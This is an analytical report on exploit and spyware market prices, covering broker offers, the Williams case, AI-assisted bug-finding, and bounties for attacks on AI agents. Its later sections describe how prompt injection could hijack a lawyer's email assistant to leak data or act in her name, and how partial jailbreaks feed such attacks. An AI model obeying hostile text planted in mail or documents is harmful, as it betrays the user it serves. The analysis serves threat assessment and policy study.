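Phones also became harder to attack in those years. Zerodium gave this as the reason for its prices in 2015, when it wrote that iOS had the "highest cost and complexity of vulnerability exploitation" of any system. It was advertising for sellers at the time, but its later prices fit the explanation. By 2019 its top Android offer had risen 25-fold in under four years, and its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, said that work by Google and Samsung had made full Android chains very hard and time-consuming to develop.

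Demand had also grown. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency budgeted $25.1 million for secret purchases of software vulnerabilities in 2013. That would have bought between 100 and 600 exploits at the prices of the time, according to the compilation. Spyware companies were becoming large customers too. NSO's yearly revenue rose from about $40 million in 2013 to about $150 million in 2015.

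These figures don't show how much of the price rise came from hardening and how much from demand. Prices also fell when supply was plentiful, which is better evidence that brokers were responding to a market and not just competing for headlines. CERT-EU cites Bekrar as saying in 2019 that the many iOS exploits on offer were driving down the price of new ones. Wccftech reported that in May 2020 Zerodium stopped buying three kinds of iPhone exploit for two to three months because it had received too many. These raise an intruder's privileges, run code in the Safari browser or escape a sandbox. Zerodium also said it would soon pay less for one-click chains without persistence. MacRumors' *Zerodium Temporarily Stops Purchasing iOS Exploits Due to High Number of Submissions* (2020) covered the same announcement. Outsiders could not check how many submissions Zerodium had, but a broker that wants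 more sellers has little reason to claim falsely that it has too many exploits.

Agents that read mail and run code have been in wide use for far less than eight years. A lack of million-dollar offers for attacks on them could therefore mean either that no market will form or that the market is at the stage the phone market had reached in 2010. Such offers could also come much sooner than they did for phones, because the brokers, contracts and government customers already exist.

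### What buyers paid before the Williams case

In one of the earliest confirmed sales of an iPhone exploit, a US government contractor paid $250,000 through a broker known as the Grugq, who kept 15% and left the developer with $212,500. The price matches the top of the range in the 2012 Forbes list, but the two figures are not independent, because the same Forbes journalist reported both.

The leaked emails of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, contain more detail. An intruder published them in 2015 among 400 gigabytes of the company's internal files. The compilation takes its figures from an analysis of the emails by a researcher named Tsyrklevich. Between 2013 and 2015 Hacking Team bought non-exclusive rights to three exploits for Adobe's Flash player from a Russian developer, Vitaliy Toropov, for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000.

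Hacking Team paid more for exclusive exploits, and it bargained. The firm Netragard listed an exploit for Adobe Reader at $100,000 and accepted $80,500, about 20% less. A second broker wanted $150,000 for an exploit that raises privileges on Windows and accepted $95,000, about 37% less. The Windows price and two of the three Flash prices fall within the Forbes ranges from 2012. The third Flash exploit sold for $1,000 less than the Forbes minimum, and the Reader exploit sold for well over the $30,000 maximum. These sales are good evidence of how buyers and sellers negotiated, but they all involve exploits for desktop software.

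The FBI reportedly paid $900,000 in March 2016 for a tool to break into the iPhone 5C of the man who had carried out a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. In 2021, The Washington Post identified the seller as Azimuth Security, a small Australian company. Zetter also names Azimuth as the tool's maker. The price comes from newspaper reporting, and no court has confirmed it.

The $900,000 the FBI paid is a poor guide to the price of a zero-click attack. The FBI already had the phone and only needed to get past its passcode. It was also buying a finished tool from a company, while Zerodium's $500,000 offer a few months earlier was a wholesale price, from a broker to researchers.

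### The Williams contracts

Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris, sells hacking tools only to the United States and its closest allies. L3Harris formed it from Azimuth and another company. Peter Williams, an Australian, became its general manager in October 2024. Between 2022 and 2025 he copied eight of its products and sold them to the broker Operation Zero. The court papers are the best public record of what a broker agrees to pay.

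Williams approached Operation Zero in April 2022 under the name John Taylor. He signed a separate contract for each product, and Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the terms of several. The first was worth about $240,000, with further payments after the buyer confirmed that the exploit worked and for any updates Williams supplied. In December 2023 he agreed to sell another product for $2 million. In June 2025 he signed a contract for $500,000, with $300,000 due at once and two later payments of $100,000, the last in September. Another contract included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

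The eight contracts came to more than $4 million. The three with known prices total $2.74 million, so the other five averaged roughly $250,000 each. Williams collected only about $1.3 million before FBI agents confronted him in August 2025. The US Department of Justice announced his prison sentence on 24 February 2026 in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

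The compilation makes a misleading comparison between Operation Zero's advertised $20 million and an average of about $162,000, which it gets by dividing the $1.3 million by eight. It calls the resulting gap of 124 to 1 the most important data point in the study of exploit prices. Operation Zero offered the $20 million for a full chain against a phone, whereas the Department of Justice describes what Williams sold as "cyber-exploit components". Prosecutors have not said which products the components attacked, and no public record shows that any was a zero-click exploit for a phone. The $1.3 million also leaves out money that was not yet due or that Operation Zero had not paid, and the average contract was worth about $500,000.

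According to the court papers, the $2 million price in one of the contracts was consistent with a bounty that Operation Zero had advertised in September 2023. At least one advertised price therefore appeared in a signed contract, though the full amount may not have been paid. The case contains no evidence that Operation Zero has ever paid $20 million for anything.

The contract prices were also lower than the tools' value to their owner, Trenchant. Williams told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million to the company, and he had sold one of those two for $240,000. Trenchant can sell the same tool to several governments over several years, while a thief makes one sale and cannot go to the best customers. The $35 million is only Williams's estimate, and prosecutors failed to recover that much. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and its parent $10 million,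 according to Zero Day, on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to give up. The $10 million is still two and a half times the face value of all eight contracts.

Williams also lost control of what he had sold. While he was still dealing with Operation Zero, he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. Trenchant's customers had paid for tools that were supposed to stay among allies, but by October 2024, when the FBI warned Trenchant of a leak, an unauthorised vendor abroad was already selling a component of one of its products.

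### Why an advertised maximum is not a sale price

A broker's highest advertised price is for an ideal exploit, and one that fails one time in five or works only on last year's phones earns less. Crowdfense's 2024 offers ran from $10,000 to $9 million for each successful submission, with partial chains priced in proportion. Zerodium said its payments depended on the target's popularity and security, how many versions the exploit worked on, how reliable it was and whether it needed unusual settings.

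Zerodium's budget was also too small for it to pay its top prices often. It reportedly spent $400,000 to $600,000 a month in 2015, so its million-dollar iPhone exploit would have taken about two months' spending. In 2019 it reportedly spent $1 million to $3 million a month, and a single Android chain at the full $2.5 million would have taken most of a month's spending even at the high end of that range.

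Staged payment lowers what a seller can expect to receive. Toropov received half of his first $45,000 at the start and the rest in two monthly instalments, and Operation Zero's later payments to Williams depended on the code continuing to work. Buyers stage payments because the software's maker could fix the flaw the day after the sale. Instalments shift part of that risk to the seller and discourage them from offering the same exploit to someone who might expose it.

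The size of the effect depends on how long exploits last. Suppose a contract for $500,000 pays $300,000 at once and $100,000 after each of the next two months, provided the exploit still works. If such exploits last 6.9 years on average, the seller can expect to collect about $496,000. If they last six weeks on average, the expected total falls to about $372,000. A seller of short-lived exploits would demand more money upfront or a higher total price, and a buyer who doubted the exploit would resist both.

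A broker who acts as an agent also takes a commission. The Grugq's 15% was typical. Maor Shwartz, the broker who disclosed his trade's payment terms in 2019, reported commissions of 15% from governments and 17% from companies. Brokers such as Crowdfense and Operation Zero instead buy exploits and resell them at prices they set. Neither the researcher nor the final customer sees both the purchase price and the resale price.

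According to the compilation, a 2022 paper by Dellago, Simpson and Woods found that brokers usually pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximums. This is plausible, but few completed sales are public, and those may not be typical because most come from people who failed to keep them secret. The best exploits may also sell for more than any list shows, if Zelenyuk was right that his competitors' lists were outdated.

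Broker prices show how much buyers value secrecy. Trend Micro runs a rival programme that buys flaws and reports them to the makers, and its contests have paid $150,000 to $250,000 for a full phone exploit chain. Crowdfense, a broker, offers 20 to 40 times as much. Trend Micro says Crowdfense offers more because its customers can keep the flaw secret and use it as a weapon.

### Whether AI bug-finding is ending this market

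AI could undermine the trade in conventional exploits by making them cheap to produce, or by helping software makers find and fix flaws so quickly that exploits soon stop working. Either way, prices should eventually fall.

Vulnerabilities have become easier to find. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of candidate vulnerabilities across the major operating systems and browsers. Some had gone undetected for years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The model found 271 bugs for one Firefox release, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high severity.

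Turning a list of bugs into a product that a broker would buy takes much more work. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a crash may give an attacker no useful control, that useful control may not lead to a reliable exploit, and that an exploit that works in a laboratory may fail against a hardened phone. Their cost model divides the total cost of generating and checking candidates by the number that are real and exploitable. If a model produces 1,000 candidates at $20 each, people check them at $200 each, and a tenth are genuine, each real vulnerability costs $2,200. If only one in 20 of those is exploitable, each exploitable flaw costs $44,000, not including the cost of proving that it can be exploited or building the exploit.

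AI agents have also begun to do much of that further work. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how the security firm XBOW used OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol model in August 2026 to build a full exploit chain for Chrome on Windows in six days. The victim only had to load a web page. A flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine let the attacker control some of the browser's memory. The attacker then used a flaw in the code that reads animated images to turn this control into a single precise write outside the engine's inner sandbox. That write corrupted Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the main sandbox, and this let the attacker run any code on the computer.

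XBOW said the AI cost about $40,000. Google paid its maximum reward of $250,000, and Crowdfense's price list goes up to $1.5 million for a desktop Chrome chain. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the researcher who built the chain with the agents, estimated that a team of four would previously have needed six to nine months to build it.

XBOW had set its staff the challenge in January, months before those six days, and its first complete Chrome chain took two months. People chose the targets, questioned the agents' results and decided which flaws to combine, while the agents searched the source code and wrote the first drafts of the exploit. The $40,000 excludes those people's salaries and the cost of the earlier months. Even so, the cost of a product near the top of the market fell sharply within a year. The exploit attacked a desktop browser and needed the user to visit a page, so it was not the most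 expensive kind.

XBOW also nearly lost the chain before finishing it, because Google already knew about one of the original flaws and the team had to swap in a replacement it had prepared. Google fixed two of the final flaws on 25 August and 3 September, 18 and 27 days after the sprint ended. It could fix them because XBOW had reported them, so those dates are little evidence of how long a secret chain would last. Google's prior awareness of the original flaw is better evidence that exclusive knowledge of Chrome flaws has become harder to keep.

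Phone makers are also making exploits harder to build. In September 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement, a protection built into the processors of its newest iPhones. It labels each block of memory with a secret tag, and the processor stops any program that tries to reach a block without the matching tag. This targets memory overflows like the one in FORCEDENTRY. Crowdfense's maximum offer for iPhone chains was the same in April 2026 as in 2024. If hardening raises prices, this suggests either that the protection had not yet affected the market or that the broker rarely revises its list.

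Exploits may now expire sooner. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) calls an exploit a half-day if the software's maker does not know about it but AI models search the same software so heavily that it probably won't stay secret for long. It is briefly as useful as any other zero-day, but its owner must then assume that a competitor, an adversary or the maker will find the same flaw. D'Antoine expects buyers to need a quick and steady supply, and she thinks a lone hacker who spends months perfecting one exploit for a huge payment probably no longer has a viable business. She also warns that an exploit may be compromised from the start if its finder used somebody else's AI model.

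Her argument is consistent with the earlier example, in which cutting the average life of an exploit worth $2 million a year from 6.9 years to one year reduced the highest price worth paying from $8.2 million to $1.8 million. But d'Antoine gives no prices or measured lifetimes. She relies mainly on sharply rising counts of publicly reported vulnerabilities, which she admits are an imperfect guide to usable exploits. She is also chief executive of Margin Research, a company in the offensive cyber trade, and her advice that buyers should work more closely with a wider range of firms would benefit companies like hers.

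Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* makes the opposite case without mentioning Margin. He agrees that a flaw found by a simple request to a public model has almost no exclusive value, because every other user can find it too, but he argues that flaws these models miss become more valuable as a result. The top advertised price rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million today, while automated testing tools kept improving. He reasons that if discovery were becoming a commodity, the extra supply would have pushed prices down.

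The rise is real, and it is good evidence that older tools, such as fuzzers, did not destroy the market for the best exploits. But it cannot show how the market has responded to the AI models of 2026, as Vlcek's argument requires. His figure of $7 million to $9 million matches Crowdfense's 2024 list, which came out two years before Mythos Preview and XBOW's chain. He also treats brokers' maximum offers as prices paid, and his figures mix different brokers and products. Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells AI bug-finding that it says goes beyond what public models can do, and his essay ends by offering readers a code audit.

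The two arguments are compatible because prices can rise as exploits' lives shorten, if the remaining exploits are scarce enough and governments badly need the access. An exploit that lasts one year could still be worth $8.2 million if each year of access were worth about $9 million to the buyer instead of $2 million. The dispute is over how many valuable flaws the best models still miss. That number is probably shrinking, since XBOW's agents found exploitable flaws in one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world.

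No public sale yet shows how prices have responded. Williams signed his last known contract in June 2025, and Trend Micro consulted Crowdfense's price list the same month Mozilla was fixing hundreds of bugs found by Mythos Preview. If d'Antoine is right, newer contracts should have shorter payment schedules, more money for replacements and lower prices for exploits in software that is heavily searched for bugs. The evidence so far supports lower production costs and more collisions, but not lower prices for the best phone chains.

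### AI developers as holders of secret weaknesses

The companies that build the strongest models now know of undisclosed security weaknesses themselves. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the announcement. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

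The two companies announced that the weaknesses exist, plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography sooner, and have not offered the methods to buyers, so they are not stockpiling in the sense that matters for a market. But spies and thieves now have another target for valuable secrets besides intelligence agencies and exploit developers. Williams, who had full access to Trenchant's code, carried it out on a portable drive even though the company kept it on a network with no connection to the internet.

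## What spyware investigations show about buyers of zero-click attacks

Many governments that spy on phones pay a mercenary spyware vendor for a complete system instead of buying exploits themselves. The system consists of the exploits, an implant (the spying program that runs on the victim's phone) and a control panel for the officers who choose the targets. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 entities in 42 countries that take part in this business. Leaked offers from the vendors NSO and Intellexa show what their customers pay for.

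### How vendors charge for phone spyware

In 2016 The New York Times obtained internal NSO emails, contracts and proposals. According to its article, which the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette carried, NSO charged a government agency in one proposal $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhone users or ten Android users. Additional targets cost much less per person, at $150,000 for ten more or $800,000 for 100 more. The annual maintenance fee after that was 17% of the total price.

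Intellexa, a group of companies that sells the Predator spyware, used a similar structure. Its *Predator Premium National System* (2021), a leaked offer, listed a price of €13.6 million for 400 successful infections, with no more than 20 phones infected at once. Victims had to open a link, and their phones needed local SIM cards. Another 100 infections cost €900,000, an implant that survived a restart cost €2.4 million, and the right to target foreign numbers cost €3.5 million. Maintenance from the second year cost 25% of the contract price, or €3.4 million a year for the basic system. SecurityWeek reported on a leaked 2022 offer that included only 100 infections, for €8 million.

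| Offer | Base price | Targets or infections included | Price for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO, 2016, smallest iPhone package | $1.15 million | 10 | $115,000 |
| NSO, 2016, with 100 extra targets | $1.95 million | 110 | $17,700 |
| Intellexa, 2021 | €13.6 million | 400 | €34,000 |
| Intellexa, 2022 | €8 million | 100 | €80,000 |

These are asking prices, and customers may have bargained, but actual spending could still be large. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* cites the Mexican government's disclosure that its agencies spent $61 million on 31 contracts for NSO's Pegasus between 2011 and 2018.

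Intellexa's terms left the customer with much of the risk that an exploit would stop working. The customer paid half the price in advance, 40% when the hardware arrived and the last 10% after an acceptance test. Brokers, by contrast, pay researchers in instalments that stop if the exploit fails. Intellexa also promised to support a particular phone or software version only once it had a way to attack it.

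A vendor can afford exploits that most customers could not buy alone. Amnesty International's *Predator Files* (2023) cites industry sources who put the cost of a full zero-click chain at more than double the $2.5 million that a major broker was then advertising. Suppose a replacement chain costs €5 million and ten customers each pay Intellexa's €3.4 million for maintenance. The vendor can then buy almost seven chains a year, enough to keep the service running if each lasts eight weeks. If each lasts six weeks, the vendor needs 13 customers. This estimate leaves out wages and assumes that somebody always has a new chain to sell, but it suggests that a vendor could build a business on agent exploits too short-lived to stockpile.

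Ten is a realistic number of customers for a spyware vendor. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analyzes a leaked 2023 Intellexa training video that shows a list of remote connections to at least ten customer systems. The instructor opened one that was in live use and browsed its logs of attempted infections. Amnesty International concludes that Intellexa's staff could also reach the part of the network that held targets' photos and messages.

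Spyware vendors usually deny having access to the data their customers collect. NSO told the European Data Protection Supervisor in 2023 that it does not operate Pegasus and cannot see the data. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, has now alleged that NSO did have access to Pegasus data (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Polish prosecutors have charged nine people in their investigation of the surveillance.

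Some governments buy through a reseller, which adds to the price. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that a reseller paid NSO $5.5 million for a system in 2015 and charged Ghana's communications regulator $8 million for it.

### How one attack can expose an exploit

Sharing an exploit among many customers also makes it more likely to be discovered and patched. After an attack on one Saudi activist exposed FORCEDENTRY, no NSO customer could use it against an updated iPhone.

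Suppose each infection has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the exploit. A customer that used all 400 infections in Intellexa's 2021 offer would have a 33% chance of exposing it. If ten customers each did this with the same exploit, the chance would be 98%.

Investigators obtained samples of an attack on Samsung phones from VirusTotal, a website where people upload files to check them for malware. Several suspicious images appeared there between July 2024 and February 2025, and Google learned of them through a lead from Meta, which owns WhatsApp. According to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the file names suggested a link to WhatsApp, and the code hidden in the images was written to run inside a particular Samsung program.

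That program provides AI features to other Samsung apps and regularly scans the pictures stored on the phone, including those WhatsApp downloads. It opened the attackers' image with a flawed image library, which wrote data outside its assigned memory and let the attackers run their own code. Because the program did not sandbox the library, this one flaw gave them access to every picture and video on the phone.

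WhatsApp does not automatically download images from strangers, so the target probably had to tap the image. Charrier and colleagues therefore classify the attack as one-click, and they have not confirmed that anyone used it before Samsung fixed the flaw. Attackers used two similar image flaws as zero-days in 2025, and both now have patches.

Intellexa's engineers worked to avoid this kind of discovery. Predator has a module that deletes the implant in predefined situations to hide it from forensic investigators, then reports the reason to its operators. An internal document from 2020 also recommends separate encryption keys for each customer, so that a breach at one does not expose the others. The document later leaked, and Amnesty International matched the file names and settings in it to samples from attacks in Egypt.

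Intellexa's Predator spyware relies almost entirely on one-click exploits, which require the target to open a link. A suspicious target can forward the link to an expert instead. In 2025, a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received such a link over WhatsApp, and Amnesty International traced it to Predator. To avoid depending on the target to open the link, Intellexa developed systems that open it automatically. One inserts the link into the target's web traffic with an internet provider's cooperation. Another, called Aladdin, places an advertisement that infects the phone as soon as it appears on the screen. These systems let Intellexa's customers infect a phone without a click by the target or a zero-click exploit, so they might also accept an agent hijack if it gave them the same result for less money.

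Other attackers can reuse an exposed exploit as an n-day. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes attacks through Mongolian government websites by hackers whom Google suspects of working for Russia. The hackers used the same exploits as Intellexa and NSO after patches had come out.

### Zero-days in use in 2025

In Google's yearly count of the zero-days that attackers used, Charrier and colleagues found 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, Google could attribute 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker.

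Decipher's *Google* (2026) reports that Google attributed 18 of those 42 zero-days (43%) to spyware vendors, 15 (36%) to state espionage groups and nine to criminals. This was the first time in Google's records that vendors were ahead of states. These figures include likely attributions. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* counts only firm ones and gives 15 for vendors and 12 for states.

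The vendors' lead is uncertain because Google could not attribute 48 of the zero-days, and a slightly uneven split of those would reverse the order. Counting flaws rather than attacks may also overstate the vendors' share of attacks. Vendors concentrate on phones and browsers, where several of the chains discovered in 2025 combined three or more flaws, while an attack on a firewall may need only one. Still, the count shows that vendors are among the main users of zero-days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* reports that Google has linked Intellexa alone to at least 15 of about 70 zero-days its analysts have documented since 2021.

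These counts leave out attacks that nobody detected. All the zero-days in Google's 2025 data have patches, so the data cannot include a stockpiled exploit that still works. Charrier and colleagues think attackers have become better at hiding, which may partly explain why browser exploits fell below 10% of the total. The leaked Intellexa video shows the log of an attack that researchers had missed, a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, where nobody had identified a Predator victim.

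Captured samples may also be worse than the attackers' best exploits. According to Ellis, the exploit developer Mark Dowd argues that attackers use whatever is enough to beat a target's defences and would have used something else if those defences had been stronger.

### What has restrained the trade

In 2019, WhatsApp sued NSO over Pegasus attacks on about 1,400 of its users. NSO claimed a form of the immunity that foreign governments have in American courts, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains. The trial court ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024, and a jury awarded damages in 2025.

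In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that she also cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million. NSO had warned her that an injunction could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025) reports that in December she refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal. The appeal was still under way in May 2026, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief (*WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026).

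The ban has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp (2026) accused NSO of continuing to target its users and asked Hamilton to hold the company in contempt. A Meta engineer said he had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with technical features that Meta associates with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not disclose exactly how he found them, because spyware companies could use the details to avoid detection. Hamilton ruled against WhatsApp in October because its evidence was not clear and convincing (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). An AI provider that sued over hijacks of its agents might face the same choice between proving its case and keeping its detection methods secret.

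The damages are unlikely to deter vendors either. NSO owes about $4.4 million, including compensatory damages, which is less than a seventh of the $32 million that one Mexican agency agreed to pay it in 2014.

Victims have had less success than WhatsApp. Pegasus was used at least 226 times against journalists and other staff of El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet. Another California judge dismissed their lawsuit on 30 September 2026 because they had not shown that the court had jurisdiction, according to *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026). Their lawyers intend to appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. European governments often refuse to answer victims' questions on grounds of national security, according to *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini,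 2026). Graphite is spyware from another vendor, Paragon.

US sanctions have not stopped Intellexa. Amnesty International found the company's Predator spyware in use in 2025, the year after the US Treasury imposed the sanctions. Recorded Future's *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* identifies a company that helped ship Intellexa's products to clients, and others in Kazakhstan and the Philippines that appear to have imported them. Resellers make this trade harder to trace, and the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls their secrecy a gap in current policy. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that a Greek court convicted Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and three others over the use of Predator in Greece, and gave them suspended sentences.

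Rules for governments have a narrower reach. The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers only flaws that American agencies know about, so it does not affect exploits that NSO or Intellexa obtain for other customers. China's rules work in the opposite direction. Ellis reports that they require newly discovered flaws to be reported to a government ministry within 48 hours. The Pall Mall Process, an international effort to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools, produced a voluntary code of practice for states in April 2025. By April 2026, 23 governments had signed it, but China had not taken part.

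The spyware trade has survived these measures, though nobody can count the attacks they prevented. *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) reports that the confirmed and suspected targets of Pegasus in Serbia include a prosecutor and a university rector who supported protests.

### How AI features open new routes into phones

Some AI features process a stranger's message before the phone's owner opens it, which creates a new route for zero-click attacks. Google Messages, for example, automatically transcribes incoming audio messages and can use every audio decoder on the phone. One of these decoders, made by Dolby, handles formats used mostly in films and television and rarely in messages.

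Project Zero (2026), Google's vulnerability research team, used a flaw in the Dolby decoder to build a zero-click exploit chain for the Pixel 9 phone. A second flaw, in a video hardware driver, gave the researchers full control. After several weeks of preparation, they found each flaw in less than two days. They estimate that the decoder exploit took eight person-weeks and a basic driver exploit took three weeks.

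Adapting the chain to another phone was easier. In a later post, Google Project Zero (2026) describes moving it to the Pixel 10, where the Dolby exploit mostly needed new memory addresses. The Pixel 10 lacked the vulnerable driver, but Project Zero found another serious flaw after two hours of reading the replacement driver's code, and wrote an exploit for it in less than a day.

Fixing the decoder flaw took much longer. Google's researchers reported it to Dolby on 26 June 2025. Samsung became the first phone maker to fix it on 12 November, and Google's own Pixel phones followed on 5 January 2026, 82 days after the flaw became public. A server-side fix to an AI assistant would avoid most of these delays, so a spyware vendor might lose an agent exploit sooner after someone reported it.

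The Dolby and Samsung flaws are ordinary memory errors, and neither attack made a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The flaws are evidence that AI features will lead to more phone exploits in the existing market, but not that spyware vendors want to hijack agents.

### What a hijacked assistant would offer these buyers

A spyware customer could target Marta, the lawyer whose AI assistant reads her mail, by putting an implant on her phone or by hijacking her assistant. The two attacks would give the customer different things.

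| | Implant on Marta's phone | Hijack of Marta's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Email, encrypted chats, photos, passwords, location, live sound and pictures | Whatever accounts and files she has connected |
| Persistence | Often until the phone restarts, unless the customer pays for more | Often one task, unless the hostile text stays where the assistant will read it again |
| Stealth | Little for Marta to notice, but traces may remain on the phone | Nothing on the phone, but copies may remain in her mailbox and the provider's logs |
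| Targeting | Phone number, internet address or advertising identifier | Email address or a document she will share with the assistant |

The phone gives the buyer far more data than the assistant does. NSO promised in its contracts a "room tap" that recorded conversations around the phone, and Intellexa's brochure listed messages from Signal and WhatsApp. An assistant that handles only mail can supply neither. But a hijacked assistant could also take actions, such as sending a letter in Marta's name or changing a file. An intelligence agency might need that, though a police force collecting evidence may not.

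Spyware customers value persistence enough to pay millions of euros for an implant that survives a restart. A hijack of an AI assistant might recur without one, because the hostile message could stay in Marta's mailbox and mislead the assistant again the next morning. But the attack would stop working without warning if she deleted the message or the provider changed the model.

Hijacking an AI assistant could be harder or easier to detect than a zero-click attack on a phone. Citizen Lab and Amnesty International look for spyware on victims' devices, but hijacking an assistant that runs on the provider's computers would leave no trace on those devices, so investigators would need the provider's help. However, a provider that knew the text of one attack could search its logs for other victims, including people who had never suspected anything. For a vendor with ten customers, a single discovery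 could expose years of operations as well as the exploit.

An email address identifies Marta as well as a phone number does, so an agent hijack can be targeted as precisely as a phone exploit. A vendor would find it harder to restrict where customers use the hijack. Intellexa limited its basic system to local SIM cards and charged extra for foreign numbers, but an email address need not be tied to a country.

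i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, charged Chinese government agencies $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, according to a March 2025 US indictment cited by Ellis. Intellexa's 2021 price of €34,000 per infected phone falls within that range, and an infected phone gives the customer the mail along with everything else on it. A hijack that reaches only mail would therefore have to be cheaper than an implant, or work on people whose phones the customer cannot infect. For domestic targets, police can often get the mail from the provider with a court order.

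State hackers may want exploits for agents inside companies and ministries more than the police forces that license phone spyware do. Charrier and colleagues found that 48% of the zero-days in 2025 were in business technology. Just over half of those they attributed to state espionage groups were in security products and in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, which can give attackers access to a whole organisation. An agent with access to an organisation's documents and internal systems would offer something similar.

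Neither NSO's price list nor Intellexa's offers include an attack on an AI assistant, and none of the attacks that Charrier and colleagues describe in detail is a prompt injection. This is only weak evidence that vendors are not interested in such attacks. The price list and offers date from 2016 to 2022, before AI assistants were common. Google counts flaws that attackers used before a patch was available. A prompt injection may never get a patch or an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, so a vendor could already be hijacking assistants without adding to Google's count.

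## What bug bounties and hacking contests pay for attacks on agents

Makers of AI assistants and contest organisers publish prices for attacks on assistants, which they pay as bug bounties and prizes. NSO and Intellexa did not list such attacks. The published prices show what a finder can earn legally, but not what a spy would pay, because the makers and organisers want the flaws fixed. Contest results also give some idea of how many people can produce these attacks.

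### Bounties from AI companies and Apple

OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, pays up to $7,500. It covers text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive data. A separate security bounty, which pays up to $100,000, covers other flaws, such as one that lets users reach data beyond their permissions.

Other AI companies have made offers between those two amounts. Google's AI bounty, which opened in October 2025 with a top reward of $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, covers injections that make an assistant leak data or take unwanted actions. Microsoft's bounty for Copilot went up to $30,000 in 2025. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 that year, but for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to break its maker's rules on many subjects. Mozilla's 0din, which buys attacks on other companies' models, started in 2024 with a maximum of $15,000.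 These amounts may have changed since.

Apple pays far more for attacks on its phones. In November 2025 it doubled its top reward to $2 million, for a zero-click chain that can do what mercenary spyware does. Bonuses for defeating Lockdown Mode, an optional high-security setting, or for finding flaws in unreleased software can raise the total above $5 million. It also raised its maximum for a one-click chain from $250,000 to $1 million.

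Few researchers earn such amounts. Apple had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each, and its largest individual rewards were $500,000.

Apple offers $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud, its online storage service, so bounties for attacks on online services can be large. That offer is a closer comparison for an agent hijack because the iCloud attack, like a hijack of Marta's assistant, would reach data on the provider's computers without touching the victim's phone. Nobody has yet demonstrated the iCloud attack to Apple, whereas contestants have hijacked agents built on every leading model they tried.

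| Bounty | What it covers | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijack of another person's agent | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, security | Serious flaw in OpenAI's systems | $100,000 |
| Apple | Broad unauthorised access to iCloud | $1 million |
| Apple | Spyware-grade zero-click chain | $2 million, before bonuses |

### Attacks that earn nothing

Finders have little reason to report an attack that the bounty rules exclude. OpenAI requires attacks to succeed at least 50% of the time, which spares its staff from investigating results they can't reproduce. But an attack that works 30% of the time is useful to a thief. If each attempt is independent, ten messages give a 97% chance of at least one success. The finder of that attack can improve it, publish it, keep it or look for another buyer.

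OpenAI's safety bounty also excludes jailbreaks, although it occasionally runs private bounties for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. In an ordinary jailbreak the user misleads the model, so there is no victim whose agent has been hijacked. The same trick may still help an attacker write a better injection. Someone who finds a new way to make a well-trained model ignore its instructions earns nothing from the public programme until they turn it into a working hijack.

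These rules mean that bounty records probably understate how many unreliable or partial attacks people know about, so a small number of rewarded reports is poor evidence that agents are hard to hijack.

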